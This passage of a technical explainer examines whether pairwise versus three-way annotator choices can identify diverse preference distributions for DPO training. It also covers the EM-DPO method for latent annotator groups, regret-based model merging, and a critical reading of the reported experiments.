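The first odd moment is the average weight, so in the linear model anonymous pairs can identify the average reward gap between any two responses. This is consistent with the earlier finding that DPO learns the wrong gap, because the two results concern different pairs. Suppose half the population has a weight of +2 and half has −1, so the average is 0.5.

| Difference in the feature | Share choosing the response with more of it | Weight implied by a single Bradley-Terry model |
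|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52.2% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 55.4% | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 51.2% | 0.50 |

The implied weight approaches the true average as the responses become more alike, because the order of averaging hardly matters when every type's reward gap is small. DPO does not benefit from this because it fits one reward function to all the pairs, including those whose responses are very different.

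A developer could in principle estimate the average weight from close pairs alone. The features would have to vary in small steps around zero, in enough different combinations to separate their effects, and the pairs shown to people would have to be unrelated to their weights. But people choose almost at random between the two responses in a close pair, so each label carries little information. At a difference of 0.1, estimating the average weight to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 160,000 labels. For a language model, the developer would also have to know the features, and Chidambaram and colleagues expect that a realistic reward model would need a very large number of them.

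### Why other theorems rule this out

Several impossibility theorems seem to contradict this. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that no method for estimating the average reward from pairwise comparisons can guarantee any limit on its error, even with only two annotators and exact win rates for every pair.

Shirali and colleagues give a version of the argument with only two equally common types and a single pair of responses. Suppose the first response wins two thirds of the comparisons. If both types choose it at that rate, each has a reward gap of 0.69, and so the average gap is also 0.69. But one type may choose it 96.7% of the time and the other 36.7%, which also averages to two thirds. The gaps are then 3.37 and −0.55, and the average is 1.41. If the first type chooses it 99.99% of the time, the average gap is about 4.3. As the first type's rate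 approaches 100%, its gap grows without limit, while the other type's gap never falls below −0.69. The average gap can therefore be arbitrarily large without any change in the labels.

The argument works because each type can have any reward for each response, so evidence about one pair gives no information about any other. In the linear model, the same weights determine the reward gaps for every pair. Suppose the two responses in the first two cases differ by 1 unit of a single feature, and consider a closer pair that differs by 0.1. If both types have a gap of 0.69 at 1 unit, the response with more of the feature wins 51.7% of the time at 0.1. If the gaps are 3.37 and −0.55, it wins 53.5% of the time. Labels on the closer pair would therefore distinguish the two populations, which labels on the original pair could not do.

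Procaccia and colleagues say that their theorem does not contradict a positive result from 2022 on mixtures of ranking models, because that result requires enough alternatives to make the problem identifiable. Shirali and colleagues also allow that further assumptions might make user types identifiable from anonymous data. The negative and positive results therefore differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions. The linear model is a strong assumption. For example, if formality adds reward up to a point and then subtracts it, a model that gives every unit of formality the same weight will extrapolate wrongly from close pairs to distant ones.

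In Proposition 5.1, Shirali and colleagues prove that, without information about the annotators, no method for ranking responses by average reward can be guaranteed to do even slightly better than guessing. This result depends on their definition of success, which allows the number of labels a method needs to depend on the average rewards, but not on how rewards vary across people.

One proof starts with any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by a large number, and adds enough indifferent people to restore the original average. If everyone prefers the first response by 1, it wins 73% of the time. If 1% of people prefer it by 100 and the rest are indifferent, it wins 50.5% of the time, and if 0.1% prefer it by 1,000, it wins 50.05% of the time. The average gap is 1 in all three cases. A population that favours the second response on average can approach 50–50 in the same way. For some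 populations, any fixed number of labels is therefore too small to tell which response has the higher average reward.

The proof also holds for linear rewards, because the model stays linear when we multiply the weights and add indifferent people. It limits what a given number of labels can guarantee, but does not establish what unlimited labels would determine in the linear model. Limiting how strongly anyone can feel would remove the problem, because a tiny minority could no longer account for the whole average.

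The variance of people's reward gaps is harder to recover than the average. Shirali and colleagues wanted to use it to correct DPO for disagreement, since the difference between the average of σ over people's reward gaps and σ of the average gap depends mainly on that variance. Their Proposition 5.2 shows that no M-estimator can reliably learn the variance from anonymous labels. An M-estimator is a method that minimises a total loss with one term per label, as DPO does. Once there are enough labels, this loss depends on the population only through the overall win rates, so two populations with equal win rates but different variances must give the same estimate.

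Populations A and B are such a case. For responses that differ by 1 unit of formality, the variance of the reward gap is 0 in A and 4 in B. Both populations fit the linear model, so assuming linearity lets us recover the average from the labels but not the variance. Recovering the variance requires another fact about the population, such as the shared preference for accuracy, or more information from each person, such as the second label that Shirali and colleagues use.

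### One model or several

Whether the missing information matters depends on what the developer wants to build. For a single model that serves everyone, Shirali and colleagues argue that the natural goal is to maximise the average reward. One reason is that a constant added to all of one type's rewards cannot be identified from the labels. Adding 10 to each of those rewards, for example, leaves the choices the same but can change which response maximises the reward of the worst-off type. It does not change which response has the highest average reward. The same is true of other weighted averages, but they count some people more than others, which would need a justification.

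The failure in Lemma 4.1 does no harm under this goal, because opposite weights cancel in the average reward just as they do in the labels. Populations A and B therefore have the same best single model. In the linear model with bounded weights, unlimited anonymous pairwise labels would be enough to identify this best single model, although DPO would not generally find it.

A developer who wants a separate model for each group needs to know the distribution of weights, not just the average. The population with 70% at +2 and 30% at −2 has an average weight of 0.8, and so does the one with 40% at +2 and 60% indifferent. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to produce either of two responses that differ by 1 unit of formality. The best single model for either population then produces the more formal response 69% of the time. In the second population, a developer could raise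 that to 88% for everyone, which would suit the people who care about formality and make no difference to the rest. In the first population, the same change would be worse for the 30% who dislike formal answers, who would be better served by a model that produced the formal response only 12% of the time.

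## Why does a choice among three responses reveal what pairs hide?

Opposite preferences no longer cancel out when people choose among three responses. Take populations A and B from the previous section. Everyone in A is indifferent to formality, while half of B gives it a weight of +2 and the other half −2, and every pairwise comparison splits 50–50 in both. Suppose each person sees three responses with formality levels of +1, 0 and −1, and picks a favourite. Members of A choose each response a third of the time. In B, people who like formality choose the most formal response 87% of the time, the middle one 12% and the least formal 2%, and people who dislike it do the reverse. Averaged over both halves, B chooses the most formal response 44% of the time, the middle one 12% and the least formal 44%.

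The middle response reveals the split because hardly anyone likes it best. When people choose only between it and the most formal response, half choose the middle one, because those who dislike formality prefer it. When the least formal response is added, most of those people choose that instead. Out of 100 labels, about 33 would go to the middle response in A and about 12 in B, and chance would rarely change either number by more than 10.

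| Weights on formality | More formal response wins a pair 1 unit apart | Chooses +1 | Chooses 0 | Chooses −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 (population A) | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half +2, half −2 (population B) | 50% | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Half +3, half −3 | 50% | 48% | 5% | 48% |
| 40% +2, 60% 0 | 65% | 55% | 25% | 21% |
| 70% +2, 30% −2 | 65% | 61% | 12% | 27% |

The last two rows are the other populations that we could not tell apart using pairwise labels. The middle response gets 25% of the choices when 60% of people are indifferent, but only 12% when those 60% are evenly divided.

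### The theorem and its conditions

*The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012) proves a general version of this for people choosing among products. Chidambaram and colleagues apply it to language models, with responses in place of products. If rewards are a weighted sum of features and each annotator makes a single choice among at least three responses, an unlimited number of anonymous choices identifies the whole distribution of weights, whatever its shape and however many types of annotator it contains, as long as three further conditions hold.

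One condition requires annotators with extreme preferences to become rare quickly enough as the preferences become more extreme. Let m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on be the population averages of |θ|, |θ|², |θ|³ and so on, where |θ| is the overall size of a person's weights. These averages must all be finite, and the sum of m₁^(−1), m₂^(−1/2), m₃^(−1/3) and so on must be infinite. This is the Carleman condition, and it ensures that no other distribution has the same moments. It holds whenever the size of the weights has an upper limit, and Chidambaram and colleagues note that normal and exponential distributions also satisfy it. A log-normal distribution does not, because its long tail makes the moments grow too fast.

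The features must also be able to take any value in some region around zero. Only differences between responses affect choices, so this requires a dataset with responses that differ slightly, in every direction and by varying amounts. A single set of three responses can show that people disagree but not how they disagree. For example, suppose 24.5% of a population is indifferent to formality and the rest are evenly divided between weights of +3 and −3. At formality levels of +1, 0 and −1, this population produces the same 44–12–44 split as population B. At levels of +0.5, 0 and −0.5, the middle response gets 24.5% of the choices in population B but 21.4% in this one.

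The theorem needs only small variation in the features, whereas Gautier and Kitamura's argument for pairs needed features with an unlimited range. Chidambaram and colleagues take the condition to mean that prompts and responses must vary along several dimensions, such as helpfulness and coherence. Real text can only approximate the continuous range that the theorem assumes. In their simulation with personality traits, each phrase scores −1, 0 or +1 on a trait, so the theorem does not strictly apply, although choices among such phrases may still identify a small number of types.

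The remaining condition is that people's weights are unrelated to what they see. A developer can meet this condition by assigning prompts and responses to annotators at random. The condition would probably fail if people judged answers to their own questions. Someone who likes formal answers may write formal questions, and the model may then give them more formal answers to choose from.

### Why three options work when two do not

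With a single feature, we can see the mechanism by repeating the earlier calculation for pairs. Give one response a feature value of d and the other two a value of 0. A person with weight θ chooses the first response with probability

p = exp(θd) / (exp(θd) + 2).

As the reward θd rises, p follows a logistic curve with slope p(1 − p) and second derivative

p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

The second derivative measures how the curve bends. If two responses are equally good, p is 1/2, so the factor 1 − 2p is zero, the curve does not bend and opposite preferences cancel out. With three equally good responses, p is 1/3 and the second derivative is 2/27, so opposite preferences no longer cancel out. Suppose members of population B see one response with a formality of 1 and two with a formality of 0. Those who like formality choose the formal response 79% of the time, 45 points above a third, while those who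 dislike it choose it 6% of the time, only 27 points below. The average is 42.5%, compared with 33.3% in population A.

Averaging over a whole population gives

P(d) = 1/3 + (2d/9) × avg(θ) + (d²/27) × avg(θ²) − (d³/81) × avg(θ³) − (5d⁴/972) × avg(θ⁴) + …

The series for three responses includes the even moments, which were missing from the series for pairs. The shared preference for accuracy in the previous section had the same effect because it, too, moved people away from the middle of the logistic curve. A third response does this even when people don't agree about anything.

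The distribution depends on all the moments, so every term must be nonzero. If t is the odds of choosing the response, p / (1 − p), then each derivative of the logistic curve is t times a polynomial in t, divided by a power of 1 + t. The polynomial is 1 − t for the second derivative, 1 − 4t + t² for the third, and 1 − 11t + 11t² − t³ for the fourth. Its coefficients are always integers, and the first and last are always 1 or −1, so by the rational root theorem the only rational numbers at which it can be zero are 1 and −1. Two equal responses give odds of 1, which makes every even derivative zero, but adding a third equal response changes the odds to 1/2, where no derivative is zero. The argument extends to several features, because a developer can vary them in different combinations.

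Larger sets of responses also work but add little to the bend. The second derivative is 0.074 for three equal responses, 0.094 for four and 0.096 for five, and it falls for larger sets.

### What happens without known features

Researchers who study rankings usually do not use the linear model. They consider a fixed list of options, such as several responses to one prompt, and let each type assign any reward to each option.

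*Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2018) gives an example in which choices among three options distinguish two populations that pairwise choices cannot. Suppose everyone gives response Z a reward of 0. In the first population, half the people give both X and Y a reward of 2, and the other half give both −2. In the second, half give X a reward of 2 and Y −2, and the other half do the reverse. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations. When people choose among all three, Z gets 43% of the choices in the first population and 12% in the second. A three-way choice can therefore show whether two responses appeal to the same people.

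If all annotators had the same rewards, three-way choices would be unnecessary. A developer could compare every response with one fixed response and work out the rewards from the win rates. Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time*, show how to do this efficiently, using only pairwise comparisons to predict choices from sets of any size.

Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins prove that for two types of equal size, choices from sets of two and three responses always identify both types' rewards. This can fail if the types differ in size. In their counterexample, one type makes up two thirds of the population, and everyone considers all the responses except one equally good. Two ways of assigning rewards to that response both give it 53% of the choices in every pair and 44% in every set of three. The shares first differ in sets of four, where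 they are 40.4% and 38.1%.

A linear feature would remove the ambiguity. If that response were the only one with the feature, a developer could halve the feature's amount and again show people three responses. People would then choose that response about 43% of the time in one population and 33% in the other. The theorem of Fox and colleagues therefore gets much of its power from the linear model, not just from the third response.

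Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that choices from sets of two, three and four always identify two types, whatever the types' relative sizes. With three types, even choices from sets of up to four can leave different populations indistinguishable. Complete rankings of a short list can have the same problem. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, show that rankings of fewer than 2k options cannot always identify k types. They cite an earlier analysis that found four voting blocs in rankings of five candidates from an Irish election. Four types can require at least eight candidates, so a different set of blocs might have fitted the votes equally well.

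These results concern the worst case, and the exceptions may be rare. Tang (2020), in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits*, proves that choices from sets of all sizes identify two types except in cases that have measure zero. Rewards drawn at random from a continuous distribution would have zero probability of being one of these exceptions.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that anonymous pairs alone can determine the reward gaps of two types of people and the share of each type, if there are at least five responses. Counting the unknowns shows why five is the minimum. With five responses, there are nine unknowns, which are four reward gaps for each type and the share of people who belong to the first type. The ten possible pairs provide ten win rates. Four responses would leave seven unknowns but provide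 only six win rates. If people instead choose from sets of three, four responses are enough, because the four possible sets provide eight independent shares. Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry and computer algebra to complete the proof.

This weakens the claim of "necessity" in the title of Chidambaram and colleagues' paper. Lemma 4.1 shows that pairs fail for some populations, but with two types and at least five responses, those populations, including Population B, are exceptional in the mathematical sense. Real groups are unlikely to be exact opposites, but near-opposites can still require very many labels, as the previous section showed. Zhang and colleagues' result also does not cover three or more types.

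A preference dataset also differs from a single long list because it typically contains many prompts with only a few responses each, and annotators never compare responses to different prompts. Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins show that, without features, labels can reveal whether the same people like two responses only if both responses appear together in some choice set. Suppose half the annotators prefer short recipes, and half prefer short explanations of the law. Anonymous three-way choices about recipes and law would not show whether the two halves are the same people. To find out, a developer would need features shared by both prompts, or a record of which labels came from the same annotator.

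### When a third response changes how people choose

The multi-option formula assumes that, for each person, adding a third response does not change the odds between the other two. A population can break this rule even if every member follows it. Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins illustrate this with researchers choosing a conference. Suppose 60% work on computer vision and always submit to the vision conference CVPR, while the rest submit to ICML, a machine-learning conference. If a second machine-learning conference appears, CVPR would probably keep its 60% and the other two would get 20% each. Under a single set of rewards, CVPR's new three-to-one lead over ICML would mean that it had 75% of the submissions when there were only two conferences, but it had 60%. A model with two types of researcher fits both the two-conference and three-conference shares.

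The theorem of Fox and colleagues still requires each individual to follow the rule, and people may not do so when two responses are almost the same. Suppose one response is formal, the other two are nearly identical informal ones, and everyone is indifferent to formality. People might first pick a style at random and then, if they picked informal, choose one of the two copies at random. The formal response would then get half the choices instead of a third. In the linear model, it would also get half if the population were evenly divided between very strong opposite weights, because half the people would always choose it and the rest never would. A developer could therefore mistake indifference for extreme division.

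Pairwise labels would not show whether annotators are extremely divided or indifferent, because both explanations predict that every pair splits 50–50. A choice among three clearly different responses could distinguish them. With formality levels of +1, 0 and −1, almost nobody would choose the middle response if annotators were extremely divided, but a third would if they were indifferent.

The opposite mistake could also occur if about a quarter of population B always chose the middle response because it seemed a safe compromise. Each response would then get a third of the choices, and B would look like A. Economists check for such problems by removing an option and testing whether the estimated weights change. A developer could similarly compare estimates from sets of four responses with those from sets of three.

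### How many labels, and how much reading?

The identification result assumes unlimited labels, and the number needed in practice depends heavily on how much the responses differ. With formality levels of +1, 0 and −1, about 20 labels from population B would put the middle response's share two standard errors below a third. With levels of +0.1, 0 and −0.1, this would take about 46,000 labels. The result still holds for nearly identical responses, but a developer would learn much more per label from responses that differ clearly.

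This example also has only one feature. With 1,000 features, there are 500,500 second moments alone, counting the average square of each weight and the average product of every two weights. Chidambaram and colleagues assume the features are known and leave open whether the result extends beyond linear rewards. A language model's implicit reward is not a weighted sum of a few known features, so the theorem does not guarantee that DPO on three-way choices will find the right groups.

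When the features are known, there are practical ways to estimate the distribution. *A simple estimator for the distribution of random coefficients*, by Fox, Kim and colleagues, treats the population as a mixture of groups with different weights. The researcher lists many possible sets of weights and calculates how often a person with each set would choose each option. The researcher then uses linear regression to find the group shares that best match the observed choices, requiring that no share is negative and that the shares add up to 1. This method uses all the data, including choices between very different options, so it does not have to measure derivatives near zero.

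Tang gives an algorithm that works without features for two types with known sizes, but it relies on an unproven assumption about identifiability. The number of labels it needs grows with the cube of the number of responses, so doubling the list multiplies the labels by about eight. It also requires people to choose among all the responses, or all but one, which would be impractical for a long list of chatbot answers.

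Three responses take about 50% longer to read than two of the same length, and the extra reading does not necessarily improve an estimate of the average preference. If people are close to indifferent, the information a label gives about the average weight is proportional to the variance of the feature within the set. For two responses at +1 and −1 this variance is 1, but adding a response at 0 lowers it to 2/3. A developer would then need 1.5 times as many labels for the same precision, and annotators would have to read 2.25 times as much. The third response is worth the extra reading if the developer wants to know how much people differ, because no number of pairs would reveal that for population B.

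Longer tasks may also make people less careful. If 30% of population B chose at random because they had not read all three responses, the middle response's share would rise from 12% to 18%. That is still well below a third, so the disagreement would look smaller but remain visible. Careless annotators who favour one position on the screen could distort the result more if the middle response always appeared in the same place, but a developer can prevent this by shuffling the order.

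## How can DPO be trained for groups that nobody has labelled?

Even if people's choices identify the groups in a population, a developer still has to find those groups and train a model for each. If the developer knew every annotator's type, they could run DPO separately on each type's labels, and if they had a good model of each type, they could assign each annotator to the type whose model best predicts that person's labels. EM-DPO starts with neither, so it uses an initial guess of one to estimate the other, then repeatedly updates each from the other.

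"EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a general method for data with a missing variable. Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin published it in 1977. Here the missing variable is the annotator's type. In Chidambaram and colleagues' method, the developer chooses the number of types, K, and trains one language model for each.

### One round of EM-DPO

A round starts by calculating how likely each annotator is to belong to each type. Let s_k be the current estimate of type k's share of the population, and let P_k(label) be the probability that model k, taken as a model of the annotator, assigns to a choice the annotator made. By Bayes' rule, the weight of type k for an annotator with m labels is

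weight_k = s_k × P_k(label 1) × … × P_k(label m) / (sum of the same product over all K types).

Suppose there are two types of annotator with equal shares of the population, and an annotator has given three labels. Model 1 assigns these labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, while model 2 assigns them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The products are 0.336 and 0.090, so the annotator's weight is 0.336 / 0.426, or about 0.79, for type 1 and 0.21 for type 2. The last label doesn't affect the weights because both models assign it the same probability. If type 1 made up only 10% of the population, the same labels would give the annotator a weight of about 0.29 for type 1.

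The formula leaves out which prompts the annotator saw because, under random assignment, annotators of every type are equally likely to see a given prompt, so that probability cancels. In the 2024 version of the paper, Chidambaram and colleagues warn that assignment may not be random in practice, since developers may give annotators prompts that suit their skills.

EM-DPO then updates the shares. The new estimate of a type's share is its average weight across all annotators.

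Finally, EM-DPO trains every model on every label, multiplying the loss by the annotator's weight for that model's type. For the first label above, ordinary DPO would push model 1 in proportion to 0.2 and model 2 in proportion to 0.7, the probabilities they assign to the opposite choice. Weighting changes these values to 0.16 and 0.15, so the label moves both models about equally, although the annotator probably belongs to type 1. Model 2 can still learn type 2's preferences because annotators who probably belong to type 2 have more weight in its training.

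The models can be separate or share some of their parameters. If they are separate, this step is K runs of DPO with weighted labels. Memory use grows in proportion to K, and computing time grows at least as fast.

Two other methods from 2024, MaxMin-RLHF by Chakraborty and colleagues and an algorithm by Park and colleagues, assign each annotator entirely to one group. The annotator in the example would count fully towards type 1, despite a 21% chance of belonging to type 2. Chidambaram and colleagues argue that fractional weights have better theoretical guarantees. If the updates are exact, a round of EM never makes the models fit the labels worse. EM may still miss the best fit, however, and training a language model only approximates an exact update.

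### The loss for three responses

EM-DPO can use three-way choices if it replaces the logistic function with the multi-option formula. Let r̂(y) again be the implicit reward of a response. If the annotator picked w and rejected a and b, the model assigns this choice a probability of

P(w) = exp(r̂(w)) / (exp(r̂(w)) + exp(r̂(a)) + exp(r̂(b))),

and the loss is −log P(w). At the start of training all three probabilities are one third and the loss is 1.10. If a model currently gives the three responses 50%, 30% and 20%, and the annotator picks the first, a training step pushes the first response up in proportion to 0.5 and the others down in proportion to 0.3 and 0.2. The most plausible rejected response therefore gets the larger push. With only two responses, the formula reduces to the ordinary DPO loss.

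Chen and colleagues had already proposed this loss in 2024 for recommender systems, which also choose among many items. Chidambaram and colleagues add the weights and use the same probability to estimate the annotators' types.

### How much an annotator's labels reveal

EM-DPO needs a record of which labels came from the same person, unless each person gave only one. Suppose that two types of people are equally common. People of type 1 prefer the first response in each pair 70% of the time, while people of type 2 choose at random. A single choice of the first response gives type 1 a weight of only 0.58. After 32 labels from a typical person of type 1, the odds that this person is type 1 are about 14 to 1. If the developer loses the record of who gave which label, EM-DPO has to treat the 32 labels as coming from 32 different people, and all the weights stay close to one half.

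One label can be enough to classify a person when the groups differ sharply and the models are already accurate. In population B, for example, someone who picks the more formal of two responses 1 unit apart has an 88% chance of belonging to the half that likes formality. With anonymous pairs, the hard part is learning the models.

Suppose EM-DPO starts with two models of population B whose weights on formality are +1 and −1 instead of the true +2 and −2. Together they predict that every pair splits 50–50, which matches the labels. No other models could fit the data better, so EM-DPO leaves these unchanged however many labels it has. With a penalty weight β of 1, each model would give its group the preferred response 73% of the time, instead of the correct 88%.

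Three-way choices correct this error. If people choose among formality levels of +1, 0 and −1, the starting models predict that 24% will pick the middle response, but only 12% do. After one exact round of EM, the weights would be about ±1.26, and further rounds would bring them close to ±2. EM searches for the models that best fit the labels, so it can't reliably find the correct explanation when others fit equally well. This is why the identification theorem in the previous section matters for training.

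### The starting point and the number of types

Training with three-way choices still depends on the starting point. The algorithm, as Chidambaram and colleagues write it, begins with K identical copies of the reference model and equal shares. If training started exactly this way and the updates were exact, every annotator would have equal weights for all types, every model would receive the same training, and the models would never separate. The models therefore need some source of difference, and the experiments used K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to assign annotators to initial groups.

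Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial assignment can still lead EM to a suboptimal solution. They suggest getting a better start by using annotators' demographics or asking a language model to guess the types. They describe the stability of EM with language models as an open area for research.

They chose K by comparing different numbers of models on validation data from each true group. The average reward margins peaked at four models or rose only slightly after that, while accuracy showed no trend. They used four for both datasets, although one had only three true types. This procedure needs extensive labels from a small but diverse set of users. A developer whose groups are completely unlabelled might not know whether such a set included all of them. Real preferences probably also vary continuously, in which case there is no true K and the types are only an approximation.

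### Merging the models into one

If the developer can't tell which type a new user belongs to, the K models are of limited use. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore propose merging them into a single model that minimises the regret of the worst-served group. A group's regret is the average reward it would get from its own model minus the average reward it gets from the merged one.

The group models already contain the rewards needed for this calculation. If r̂_k is the implicit reward of model k, then

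regret of group k = (average of r̂_k over model k's responses) − (average of r̂_k over the merged model's responses).

The unknown term β log Z(x) cancels because both averages are over the same prompts. Training then minimises the largest regret plus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. A regret can be negative because each group's model maximises that group's reward minus the penalty, so a model further from the reference may have a higher reward. The method counts negative regrets as zero.

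Doing this directly takes a lot of computation and loses much of DPO's simplicity, because the merged model has to generate new text throughout training and all K group models have to score it. A variant that needs less computation keeps the group models as they are and looks for the best probabilities of picking each one. Chidambaram and colleagues treat this as a game in which one player sets the probabilities and the other picks the group with the largest regret. Standard methods can solve such games efficiently.

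Their experiments used a third variant, which trains a new model with DPO. It starts by weighting all groups equally, and weights each annotator according to the groups they probably belong to. After some training, it measures each group's regret and raises the weights of groups with larger regrets. This saves computation, but each training step still fits one Bradley-Terry model to the labels of people who disagree. With unlimited labels, the result would follow a reweighted Borda count, which does not necessarily minimise the largest regret.

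### Average reward or smallest regret?

Whether the worst-served group should have priority is partly a question of values, but some rules for combining the types' rewards for a response into one number also have a technical problem. They can rank the responses differently depending on which set of rewards is used, even when every set is consistent with people's choices. Shirali and colleagues show in Proposition 3.1 that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards, plus a constant, avoids this problem.

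The proposition rules out maximising the lowest reward of any group, which is the aim of MaxMin-RLHF, because the labels leave a constant in each group's rewards undetermined. Chidambaram and colleagues make the same objection in their 2024 version. They add that maximising the lowest reward may be the wrong aim even if everyone's scale starts at 0. Suppose that one user gives three responses rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, while another gives them 0, 10 and 1. Maximising the lowest reward selects the third response, although the second would give the first user 0.01 less and the second user 9 more. Minimising the largest regret selects the second response.

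Regret avoids the problem of the unknown constant because it depends only on differences between rewards. Proposition 3.1 doesn't rule out regret, because it covers only rules that evaluate a response using its own rewards, whereas regret also depends on the best alternative available to the group. Shirali and colleagues note that Borda count falls outside the proposition for a similar reason.

Like Borda count, regret depends on which alternatives are included. Suppose group 1 gives responses X and Y rewards of 2 and 0, while group 2 gives them 0 and 3. Without a penalty, the model with the smallest worst-case regret produces X 40% of the time and Y 60%. Now add a response Z, to which group 1 gives a reward of 4 and group 2 gives −5. The merged model never produces Z, but its share of X rises to 80%, because group 1's regret is now measured against Z's reward of 4 instead of X's reward of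 2. If the groups are the same size, Y has the highest average reward in both cases.

Group size also matters. In the population where 70% of people give formality a weight of +2 and 30% give it −2, suppose β is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to produce either of two responses 1 unit apart.

| Aim | How often the model gives the formal response | Regret of the 70% | Regret of the 30% |
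|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward, minus the penalty | 69% | 0.38 | 1.14 |
| Smallest worst-case regret, plus the penalty | 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 |

If the groups made up 99% and 1% of the population, the model with the highest average reward would give the formal response 88% of the time. The model with the smallest worst-case regret would still give it 50% of the time, so the 1% would have as much influence as the 99%. The result could also change if the developer chose a larger K and EM-DPO split off a small group with unusual preferences.

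The case for minimising regret is strongest when the annotators are not representative of the users. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that a group that is rare among annotators may be common among users, and that a rule that ignores group sizes doesn't carry this imbalance into the model. Minimising regret also prevents small gains for the majority from causing a large loss for a minority. Shirali and colleagues favour the average reward instead, because it counts each annotator equally.

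A developer can use EM-DPO without adopting either aim, because the group models, if they are right, also determine the best single model for average reward. To get that model, the developer raises each group model's probability for a response to the power of that group's share, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across all responses. In the 70–30 example, this gives the formal response a probability of 69%, as in the table. For real text, the developer would have to approximate the rescaling.

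### The personality experiment

The small 2024 simulation was an easy test of EM-DPO. Each of the three groups had a different favourite among three responses, and the favourite led by 15 points of reward on average, so annotators almost always picked it when it was offered. EM-DPO recovered the groups' shares of the sample (53.5%, 33.5% and 13%) from ten labels per annotator. Plain DPO served only the largest group, while the merged model gave all three equal regret. Chidambaram and colleagues left open whether the method would work with large language models.

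The later experiments used the open model Mistral 7B and five rounds of EM, but the annotators were still simulated. The figures below come from the October 2025 preprint by Chidambaram and colleagues.

The personality experiment described earlier had three types of annotator, two of them with exactly opposite preferences, and each annotator gave one label. The table shows how often the models predicted each type's choices, along with an average weighted by the types' shares.

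| Training | First opposed type | Second opposed type | Third type | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| EM-DPO, pairwise labels | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% | 58.0% |
| K-means then DPO, three-way choices | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% | 57.3% |
| K-means then DPO, pairwise labels | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% | 56.1% |
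| Plain DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% | 58.0% |

Three-way choices improved EM-DPO's accuracy where the theory predicts they should, by 6.9 and 3.4 percentage points for the two opposed types. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points for the third type. With pairwise labels, EM-DPO was no better on average than plain DPO.

The improvement closed only a small part of the gap to training with known types. Accuracy for the opposed types remained at 58%, compared with 76–77% when the developer knows each annotator's type. Part of that gap may be due to the amount of data, because Chidambaram and colleagues gave the comparison models a lot of data as well as the true types. But the result is far from the full recovery that the theorem guarantees with unlimited labels.

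The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs. If each accuracy was measured on the 256 evaluation examples listed in the paper's settings, its standard error is about 3 points. The difference between two independent accuracies then has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so even the 6.9-point gain is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero. Testing both formats on the same examples might reduce this uncertainty. Variation between training runs would add to it, and could be large for a method that depends on its starting point.

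The scoring method also favours EM-DPO. For each type, Chidambaram and colleagues report the model with the highest average reward margin on that type's evaluation data. This tests whether a suitable model exists, not whether a developer could find it for a new user. Selecting the best model can also raise the score by chance. If four unrelated models guessed at random, the most accurate would typically score about 53% on 256 examples, so the 51.5% for one opposed type with pairwise labels is no evidence that EM-DPO learned anything about that type. The K-means baseline had only two clusters, so it had fewer chances to benefit from this selection.

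A three-way choice also carries more information than a pairwise label, up to 1.58 bits instead of 1, whether or not the groups are opposites. It shows that one response beat two others. This could explain some of the improvement. The K-means baseline, which groups people by the text they chose and doesn't fit a mixture of preferences, also improved with three-way choices, by 0.7 to 1.6 points. But EM-DPO's gains for the opposed types were larger, and the third type didn't gain at all, which suggests that extra information is not the whole explanation. A fairer comparison would give annotators the same amount to read in both formats, and a useful control would repeat the test with no opposed types.

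EM-DPO with three-way choices had the highest accuracy for the opposed types, but plain DPO predicted the third type better, at 66.6%. The K-means baseline with three-way choices also had a higher reward margin than EM-DPO for the first opposed type, at 0.246 compared with 0.152. These results only partly support Chidambaram and colleagues' conclusion that EM-DPO with three-way choices performed best on both accuracy and reward margins.

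### The opinion-survey experiment

The other experiment tested EM-DPO with linked pairwise labels. It used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey answers from many countries on subjects such as politics, religion and economics. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). Each simulated person answered 32 questions, so the 1,500 people in the training data supplied 48,000 pairs. The test data had another 400 people.

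The simulation produced each label by drawing an answer according to the proportions in the person's country, then picking another option at random as the rejected answer. For example, a simulated Mexican had an 84% chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers. GPT-4 also rephrased every question ten times, so that the researchers could train on eight wordings and keep three for validation and testing.

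This design suits EM-DPO. For any two answers, the odds of choosing one over the other equal the ratio of their proportions in the country, so the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly within each country. The simulation also draws each of a person's answers independently, so country is the only thing that connects them. Real people in the same country differ in lasting ways, and their religious and political views often go together. With real data, EM-DPO might therefore find groups that cut across countries.

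| Training | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| K-means then DPO | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| Plain DPO | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |

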